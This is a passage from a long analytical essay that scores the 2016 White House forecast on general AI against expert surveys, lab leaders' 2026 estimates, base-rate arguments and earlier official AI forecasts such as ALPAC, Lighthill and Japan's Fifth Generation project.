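The White House report's date of 2040 is the median for all 170 respondents. It was strongly influenced by those from the general AI conferences, who made up 42% of the sample and had mostly chosen to work towards general AI. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts. A sceptical official could reasonably have used the most-cited authors' median of 2050 instead.

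Counting only the most-cited authors lowers the survey's forecast for 2036, but not to the White House's 10%. Those authors reached 10% in 2024, twelve years earlier than the White House. A straight line from there to their 50% in 2050 gives about 28% in 2036, compared with 41% for the whole sample. Differing definitions explain some of the gap, because AI could do "most" professions as well as a typical person and still fall short of the council's "full range". Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have said what they meant by "most".

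### Machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is a better record of expert opinion at the time. Its survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, when the White House was holding most of its workshops. Grace and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The results came out in 2017, so the council could not have used them.

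Grace and colleagues used a stricter standard than the council, requiring unaided machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2036 at about 22%, just above the "very unlikely" band.

But Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a different question, about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. Counting from 2016, the 10% date is 2036, the same as the working figure for the White House forecast.

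The two questions describe almost the same event, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about occupations, which may have made full automation seem further off. They may also have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, although the question was about what was feasible. Nobody has established why the answers differ, but a change in wording could apparently halve a researcher's figure for 2036.

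Forecasts also varied by where respondents had earned their undergraduate degrees. Those who had studied in Asia gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. If the chance is the same every year, these figures imply about a 37% and a 17% chance by 2036. The North American group therefore did think general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, as US intelligence analysts define the term. The White House consulted mainly in the United States, so it may have accurately reported what it heard but mistaken a national view for a general one.

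### The same 20 years and a different conclusion

Five months before the White House report, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). In it, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that minimum and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

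Transformative AI is AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs, at about the cost of employing people, would probably qualify. A system that did all the scientific work behind some revolutionary technology might also qualify, even if it were useless at everything else. General AI would very likely be transformative, but transformative AI need not be general, so the chance of general AI should be the same or a little lower. Someone who gave transformative AI a 12% chance and general AI an 8% chance could have agreed with both statements.

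The two organisations nevertheless drew opposite conclusions. Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016, and Karnofsky said the estimate was important to that decision. The council thought long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. They differed mostly in how much weight they gave to a small chance of an enormous change.

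Governments often act on chances of this size. US rules require flood insurance on many mortgaged homes in areas with a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 18%, which an intelligence analyst would also have to call "very unlikely". Readers can see a reason to prepare in "at least 10%", but "very unlikely" encourages them to treat the chance as zero.

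Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He distrusted surveys because respondents mostly gave off-the-cuff answers. Grace and colleagues' results partly support him, since a third of the people they asked had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when such AI would arrive. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were friends of his and, as he said, not a representative sample.

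He also argued, as the council could have, that money and people were pouring into AI and that anyone who extrapolated from past progress would miss their effect. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion. Such an influx doesn't guarantee faster progress, but it is a good reason to be less sure of a long wait. The argument was also right, since the models that later met the council's milestones needed far more money and computing power than a 2016 research project.

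### What industry researchers were saying

The council attributed its view to the "private-sector expert community". The best-known industry sceptic was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. Ng likened trying to stop AI from turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He was talking about hostile AI, not general AI, but the remark suggests he thought general AI was also very far off.

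Others in industry disagreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written in 2011 that he expected human-level AI in about 2028. OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Amodei and Olah, two of the researchers behind Karnofsky's estimate, worked at Google when he published it. DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded to build general AI, so it would be odd for a consensus on the subject to exclude them.

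Survey evidence can't establish what industry researchers as a group believed, because 82% of Grace and colleagues' respondents worked in academia and only 21% in industry (a few did both). It does show that individual researchers disagreed widely. Most experts expected general AI to take decades, but the council was wrong to imply that nearly all of them ruled out an earlier date.

### Stanford's two panels

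The first report of Stanford's AI100 study, published in September 2016, was more cautious in its scepticism than the White House judgment. Its panel looked at how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. It did not forecast a date for general AI.

The second panel, in 2021, again gave no date. It described current methods as "still far from" fully general AI and considered it possible that AI would never gain common sense without a closer connection to the physical world. But the panel also said that networks trained to fill in missing text were a promising route to more general systems. That was a better guide to the next five years than the US commission's "decades away", which came out in draft eight months earlier. The two Stanford reports can't be scored for accuracy on general AI, and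 they gave policymakers little to use in planning.

### How the medians moved

Researchers' overall estimate of when general AI would arrive barely changed between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues' first survey, in 2016, implied a 50% chance by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2060, based on a survey in late 2019. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could be chance. The 2022 survey again gave 2060, even though GPT-3 had come out in the meantime.

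*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It found a 50% chance of general AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey of the year before. That earlier survey had 738 respondents, according to the journal version of the paper (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues). The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but this seems to have made little difference.

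The wording of the question still affected the answers. Respondents gave a 10% chance of automating every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Answers also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Those who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, on average, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they average the two.

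The White House forecast gives a probability for a fixed year, and forecasts in that form put general AI later. If officials asked researchers how likely it was within 20 years, they probably heard more scepticism than if they had asked when it would arrive.

Two further problems make these medians less reliable than they look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part. Each person also gives only three points, so analysts have to choose a curve to fit through them and a way to combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment.

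A further survey, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. Researchers have been too optimistic about physical work, though. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, and robots still can't.

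### Estimates in 2026

The longest of the prominent current estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters expected it by 2047.

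Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance by 2039, which scales down to roughly 15% by October 2036. Medians can't strictly be multiplied this way, but the result is close enough to show that LEAP's experts would still call general AI "very unlikely" by the White House's due date. Their demanding definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. A system that only matched an average adult would fail, so the chance of general AI in the White House sense could be higher.

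The shortest estimate with a detailed argument comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The estimate assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although the group itself wants a pause.

Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. The surprise is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but the new forecast relies on a rough measurement and a model that had just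 failed, so another measurement could move it again.

Leaders at Google DeepMind are nearly as optimistic. In 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. In November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Legg defines this as AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which is close to the "average adult" reading of the White House definition. His view has hardly changed since 2011, so he is not just reacting to recent excitement. But both men help run a company that gains if investors and recruits believe general AI is close.

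Staff at AI companies may also know things that outsiders don't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading labs that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Lab researchers' access to unreleased models or enthusiasm for their employers could explain the difference.

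### Who has been right lately

Recent forecasts provide some evidence about which side to trust. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. LEAP's spring survey is another example of experts expecting slower progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

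Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years also took up to three times as long, general AI would arrive in the second half of 2035 at the latest, about a year too early for the White House forecast to be right. Delays of a few months are a weak guide to delays of several years, but leaders would have to be much more overoptimistic than they have been lately for the forecast to hold.

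Some evidence also supports the slower forecasts. Todd found that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far, and LEAP's definition of AGI depends on AI doing real jobs well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores lead to general AI.

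### An interim score

If today's estimate of the chance that general AI arrives by October 2036 is *q*, a 10% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.01 + 0.8*q*, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. An estimate of the chance of arrival by 2028 or 2029 is also a minimum for the chance by October 2036, because the later deadline includes the earlier one.

| Whose estimate | Chance by October 2036 | White House's expected score |
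|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023, every occupation | About 10% | 0.09 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | About 15% | 0.13 |
| Researchers in 2023, every task | About 28% | 0.23 |
| Lifland and colleagues, if nobody slows AI down | At least 35–65% | At least 0.29–0.53 |
| Hassabis | Over 50% | Over 0.41 |
| Legg | At least 65% | At least 0.53 |

Hassabis gave no probability, so his entry in the table is based only on the assumption that he thinks general AI is more likely than not. The minimums are probably far too low. For example, someone who gave a 65% chance of general AI before 2028, and a 10% chance in each later year if it had not yet arrived, would reach about 86% by October 2036, for a score of 0.70.

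The White House did very well by LEAP's estimate and badly by Legg's. A reader who can't decide between them can give equal weight to 15% and 86%, which produces an estimate of about 50%. The White House then scores 0.41, clearly worse than the 50% forecast. It falls behind once the combined estimate passes 30%, and giving Legg's estimate only about a fifth of the weight is enough for that. At least that much weight is justified, because forecasters who expected slower progress have often fallen behind recently. The White House forecast therefore looks wrong, though someone who trusts LEAP's experts almost completely can still defend it.

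The last table scores the forecasts of the time in the same way, using three possible estimates for today.

| Forecast for 2036 | If today's estimate is 15% | If it is 50% | If it is 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 10% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, every task, 22% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, 28% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, 41% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

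These groups were forecasting slightly different events, and the researchers who answered about every occupation would score the same as the White House. Still, the officials gave up a lot of accuracy if general AI comes early and gained almost nothing if it doesn't. If they had adopted the most-cited authors' 28%, their expected score would be 0.01 worse if LEAP's experts are right and 0.24 better if the short-timeline forecasters are. The "unlikely" in Holdren and Smith's December letter came close to 28%.

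## Older official forecasts of AI whose outcomes are known

Governments have been judging the prospects of AI since the 1960s, and three of their early forecasts can now be checked. An American committee in 1966 and a British reviewer in 1973 were pessimistic and mostly right for their periods, while Japanese planners in 1982 were too optimistic by decades. These results seem to support the White House, which defended its long timeline partly by pointing to AI's history of excessive optimism, though that history also gave it reasons to be less confident.

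### Machine translation in the United States, 1966

By the mid-1960s, US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, mainly hoping to read Soviet science in English. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on what to fund next, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

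ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as producing useful text in another language without human translation or editing. The committee wrote that there had been no such translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It conceded that machine translation might still come suddenly but thought this "very unlikely". Holdren and Smith used the same phrase about general AI fifty years later.

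The committee had good evidence. It printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system listed several meanings when it couldn't determine the right one, so onions became "onion/bow", and another translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". In a separate test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. With editing, the Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per thousand words, while contract translators charged $33. The committee also noted that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English than any of the four systems did a decade later. The 1954 sentences had been simple or specially selected, which made the early results "deceptively encouraging".

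Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. But he thought a machine would first have to understand what it was translating, which required basic knowledge that nobody had. He said it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would get it.

ALPAC's forecast was right. Although Air Force analysts read rough machine output in the 1970s, the National Science and Technology Council judged in 2016 that automated translation had become usable only "in the last several years". If ALPAC's "very unlikely" meant a 10% probability over the next twenty years, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.01.

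The committee's other argument, that machine translation was not needed, has held up poorly. The committee reasoned that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month, and that scientists who needed a lot of Russian could learn to read it in 200 hours or less. It asked whether machines could replace existing translators more cheaply, but did not consider how much people would want to translate if translation were instant and free.

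The forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, since the report discouraged research that could have proved it wrong. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions with machine translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, notes that research did not stop at once and continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere. Researchers in Canada, Europe and Japan also kept going, and they didn't achieve fluent general translation quickly either, so the cuts may have delayed it, but probably not by decades.

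The committee had wanted research on language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, after colleagues worried that officials would read the report as a reason to end all of it. Their worry was reasonable, because most of the funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996).

### British AI research, 1973

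Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics who worked outside AI, wrote the British review alone. Brian Flowers, who ran the Science Research Council, had asked him to assess AI for the council, which funded much of the country's academic research.

Lighthill divided AI into three parts: advanced automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and building robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought the first two were worthwhile, though disappointing, and saw little value in the third. Looking about 25 years ahead, he expected automation and brain research to separate and join neighbouring sciences, leaving no unified field of AI.

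His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 ways for both sides to play one move each, and about 590 trillion ways for them to play five each. A method that worked on a toy problem could therefore be hopeless on a real one, unless people gave the program detailed knowledge of which possibilities to ignore.

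Lighthill was right about what machines would be able to do over the next 25 years. In 1998 nobody had a general-purpose robot, and the most successful commercial AI programs of the 1980s had relied on rules that specialists supplied for one narrow subject, much as he had implied. He was wrong that the field would break up, since AI still had its own conferences, journals and university departments. He also dismissed the connection between brain research and advanced automation, but neural networks, which began as simplified models of the brain, eventually became the main tool of advanced automation.

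The obstacle Lighthill described, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search, was real but not permanent. Faster computers overcame it in chess. In Go, which has far more possible positions, neural networks learned which moves were worth considering.

After the report, British AI funding shrank and became concentrated in a few universities. In 1983 the government, worried about Japan, returned to AI with the Alvey programme, a large collaboration between industry and universities.

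### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry expected the main computer applications of the 1990s to involve reasoning with knowledge rather than calculating with numbers. In 1982 it began a ten-year project to build the machines for this. Early plans included computers that would translate, understand speech and answer questions in ordinary language. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, then about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

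The planners bet that programmers could express knowledge as statements in formal logic, from which a computer would draw conclusions, and that many processors working in parallel would make this fast enough to be useful.

The project built working parallel machines, but not the applications that had made it famous. By 1992 its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was facing criticism at home and abroad because, he said, "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The remark comes from a *New York Times* story that San José State University reproduces. Ordinary computers had also improved so quickly that few customers wanted computers specialized for logic.

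The Fifth Generation plan was about thirty years too optimistic, if the test is a computer that can hold a useful conversation on most subjects. It was right to pursue parallel hardware, since today's language models run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, but its reliance on logic was a serious mistake. It shouldn't be judged purely as a forecast, because officials who want money for an ambitious project have a reason to describe the best it might achieve.

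| Official judgment | What happened | Mark for its period |
|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966: useful machine translation very unlikely soon | Took more than 40 years for general text | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973: no general-purpose robots, and AI splits up within about 25 years | No such robots by 1998, but the field stayed together | Right about capability, wrong about the field |
| Fifth Generation, 1982: computers that reason and converse within about ten years | Parallel machines by 1992, conversation in the early 2020s | Too optimistic |

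The sceptics have the better record in these cases, but three famous examples are a small and unrepresentative sample. The earlier sceptics also made their judgments after progress had disappointed people. ALPAC could show that ten years of work had produced worse English than the 1954 demonstration, and Lighthill was reviewing a field that had missed its own targets. The White House made its forecast when AI was improving faster than experts had expected, so it could not point to a decade of stagnation, which was the best evidence the earlier sceptics had. Rapid progress doesn't make scepticism wrong, because AI also seemed to be advancing quickly in the 1950s, just before many of its early promises failed.

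### Simon's chess forecast

In footnote 14, the National Science and Technology Council supported its long timeline with two examples of forecasts that had been too optimistic: early predictions about machine translation and one by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. According to the council, Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

This is accurate, though Simon made the prediction jointly with Allen Newell. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, but the first undisputed success in mathematics came with the proofs of 2026,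 almost seventy years after the forecast.

The council left out a better example, Simon's 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. He was predicting something very like general AI over the same length of time the White House chose, and machines in 1985 fell far short of it.

Examples like these show that a leading expert can be badly wrong, but not how often experts are wrong or in which direction. In March 2016, seven months before the White House report, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away.

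In 2016 the council described machine translation as "by no means fully fluent". Within a few years it was fluent between most major languages, after half a century of slow progress. An official who knew only about the slow progress would not have predicted this.

### Were long-range forecasts no better than coin flips?

The council's remark about coin flips, in footnote 45, came from a 2012 review that Carrie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, carried out for the Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. Forecasts were generally more accurate than uninformed guesses, and six of the eight methods were significantly better than a theoretical random guess. Forecasts further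 into the future were less accurate. The council's remark is compatible with these findings, but the footnote omits that forecasting had worked fairly well overall.

The phrase "coin flips" is also misleading. Mullins co-wrote a related journal paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. A 2016 forecast that general AI would arrive in 2036 could be off by six years either way, so it would succeed if general AI arrived from 2030 to 2042. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14% of longer-range ones did.

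A coin flip is a sensible comparison for a question with two equally likely answers, but a date has many possible answers, so the success rate of a random guess depends on the range of dates considered. If guesses were spread evenly over the next fifty years, a guess with a twelve-year window would be right 24% of the time, compared with 6% if they were spread over two centuries. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found the random-guess comparison used by Fye and colleagues unconvincing.

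The most important result for the White House argument is Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. The record of technology forecasts in general is therefore a reason to widen the range of predicted dates on both sides, rather than to push a predicted date later. A forecaster who applied this finding would have put more probability on the years before 2036, unless there was separate evidence that AI forecasts in particular tend to be too early.

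### The habit of saying "20 years"

As evidence, the council cited a 2014 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had collected 95 predictions of general AI made between 1950 and 2012. The council said most of them put it "in the next 20 years", but Armstrong and colleagues found only a noticeable cluster, with a little over a third of the predictions giving a date between 15 and 25 years away.

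An earlier paper by Armstrong and Sotala, using the same collection of predictions, had reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise was worthless here. In May 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Correcting the error did not remove the cluster around 20 years, but it weakened the case for ignoring experts.

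There are two other reasons not to rely heavily on the cluster. Many of the 95 predictions were too recent to have come due by 2016, so nobody could yet count them as failures. And people who publish a date for general AI are probably more excited about it than those who don't, so the collection may reflect who volunteers predictions more than the views researchers give when asked.

If forecasters have been saying since the 1950s that general AI is 20 years away, the early forecasts were wrong. Their failure is a good reason to distrust a new 20-year forecast based only on enthusiasm, but it gives little reason to think the true figure is always much more than 20 years, because any technology that arrives was once 20 years away.

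### What sixty years of failure implied

The argument from history can be made more precise with a base rate. AI research began as a named field in 1956, so by 2016 it had gone 60 years without producing general AI. A simple formula, a version of Laplace's rule of succession, turns this into a chance of success in the years ahead:

chance = *m* / (*n* + *s* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of years of failure so far, *m* is the number of years ahead, and *s* is the forecaster's initial scepticism, expressed as extra years of failure. For 2016, *n* is 60 and *m* is 20.

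| Starting scepticism (*s*) | Chance of success in the first year of research | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% |
| 120 years | 0.8% | 10% |
| 300 years | 0.3% | 5% |

The top row is too generous, because a 50% chance of general AI in its first year is unreasonably high. The White House's 10% is well within the range of the more plausible answers, so it was a reasonable forecast on this simple reading of history.

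The formula's weak point is that it gives every year equal weight. Researchers in 1966 had computers with little power, hardly any digital data and few colleagues. One page before footnote 14, the council itself attributed the latest wave of progress to big data, better machine learning and more powerful computers, and it described industry's growing investment. If the next 20 years contain three times as much research effort as the previous 60, they should count as 180 years at the old rate. With a starting scepticism of 120 years, the chance of general AI by 2036 becomes 180 / (60 + 120 + 180), or 50%. With 300 years, it is 33%.

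This calculation may also exaggerate. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later work can achieve less per dollar, and more computing power doesn't help if progress requires a new idea. The true multiple is also a matter of opinion. But a forecaster who accepted the council's account of why AI was improving could not also assume that the next twenty years would be like the previous sixty.

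History therefore gives much more reason to doubt short timelines than to be confident in a long one. The council used the unreliability of forecasts to discount other people's dates but remained confident in its own judgment. It could fairly have used this history to say that nobody knew when general AI would arrive.

### How accurate official forecasts are

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as those from other sources, so governments do not seem to be especially bad at forecasting. However, the government forecasts needed more interpretation before anyone could check them, as does the 2016 report.

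The most encouraging study of long-range forecasts is a US Army paper, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including an Army study of future warfare, a magazine article and a novel by a serving intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

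This is far above the 14% for long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as true if the technology existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, even if it had appeared many years earlier. Their test therefore measures whether forecasters knew what was possible and hardly measures their timing. The forecasters also knew what armies were trying to build. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements and deleted caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which could have raised or lowered the scores. Both men held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-term research planning works.

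The study's biggest limitation, which matters most for AI, is that it covers only technologies that forecasters had predicted, not those they had missed. It acknowledges that failing to foresee an important technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes. If general AI arrives before 2036, the White House will have made the kind of error the study leaves out.

Forecasters predicted information technology more accurately than physical machinery. In Kott and Perconti's study, statements about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) reports a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, which examines 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered very likely by 2000 when they wrote in 1967. A panel judged about 80% of the forecasts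 about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could extend steady trends in computing, with capability rising and costs falling. Such trends are only partly useful for forecasting AI. In 2016 an official could have projected how much computing power researchers would have in 2036, but nobody knew how much general AI required. The trends did imply that researchers would soon be able to try things that had always been too expensive. The council described these trends but gave no sign of having used them in its forecast.

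Intelligence agencies have a good record of forecasting nearer-term, more familiar events. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, and their probabilities were well calibrated. They erred mainly by being too cautious, since events they considered likely happened even more often than they predicted. But most of these forecasts concerned political and military events within about a year, often in countries the analysts had studied for a long time. General AI is a single event with no precedent, and the White House was looking twenty years ahead. The study therefore supports writing down probabilities and checking them more than it supports trusting officials on AI.

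Few long-range forecasters get that kind of check. Muehlhauser looked for past exercises to learn how well people predict events at least ten years away, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and many of their statements were too vague to judge right or wrong. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could describe a chess computer or general AI. In the best-known exercises he found, nobody involved in the original work seems to have checked whether the forecasts came true.

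## How later government assessments and the reports' own authors changed their view

The White House subcommittee expired in 2017 and never revisited its forecast. Other official bodies continued to discuss general AI, but they mostly avoided saying how likely it was by a given year. They gave ranges, described disagreements and wrote scenarios, and they began to plan for early dates like those the White House had mentioned only in a footnote. Several people behind the reports of 2016, 2017 and 2021 have since spoken about general AI, and their views have not all moved in the same direction.

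### The Pentagon's advisers, 2017

While the White House was holding its workshops, the Pentagon's research office asked similar questions of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government. The office thought robots would need general AI to cope with open, uncertain environments, and it asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs. JASON heard from AI researchers in June and July 2016 and answered in January 2017.

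JASON replied "Generally speaking, no" in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The group saw a revolution in narrow AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest. The report describes the field in 2017, and its findings and recommendations give no date for AGI, so they can't be scored as a timeline.

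Events have tested one of JASON's predictions, that deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which had produced the recent advances) "may impact AGI only modestly". That prediction looks wrong. Five months after the report, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and deep learning has since produced every system that anyone now seriously calls general.

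Part of the problem was that JASON expected a general AI to set its own goals, so it regarded the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles as "not even a small step" towards one. The White House definition concerns only what a machine can do. Language models have become much more general, and can now translate, program and explain chemistry on request, without choosing any goals. Someone watching for independent goals could easily have missed this progress.

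The group also came close to a better forecast when it discussed a photograph of a street musician. It noted that no machine could tell whether a passer-by was likely to leave a tip, but thought deep learning might one day discuss the question plausibly, given a large enough record of human activity. Chat models that accept images can now do this, and much of their information about tipping came from text.

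### A serious risk with no date

In September 2021, eight months after the US commission's draft called breakthroughs "decades away", the UK government wrote in its *National AI Strategy* that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Ministers gave no date or probability, and "long term" suggests they still thought general AI was distant. Their timeline may have been no shorter than the American one, but they promised a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" and said they would work with defence and security officials to prevent catastrophic risks. The White House council had also wanted monitoring, but it thought long-term worries should have little effect on current policy.

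### From 2025 to never

Two years later, British officials preparing for an international summit at Bletchley Park asked more than 50 experts about the future of AI. In the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), their forecasts for general AI range "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at leading labs thought some form of it possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). Others thought it would never be possible. Officials also reviewed surveys from 2011 to 2022, which gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of general AI.

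This range is similar to the White House's, which ran from 2030 to centuries away. But the White House council had put its range in footnote 14 and a consensus in the main text, while the British officials reported a "widespread divergence of opinion" in the main text and didn't say which side was right.

The officials had reasons to distrust both sides. Many of the experts who expected general AI soon had a commercial interest in saying so, because companies need to attract investors and users. Independent experts had less to gain, but they usually couldn't examine the most advanced models. The officials accepted that developers might know more than outsiders about what the next generation of models would do. Discounting the labs' forecasts for bias therefore also means discounting some of the best-informed evidence.

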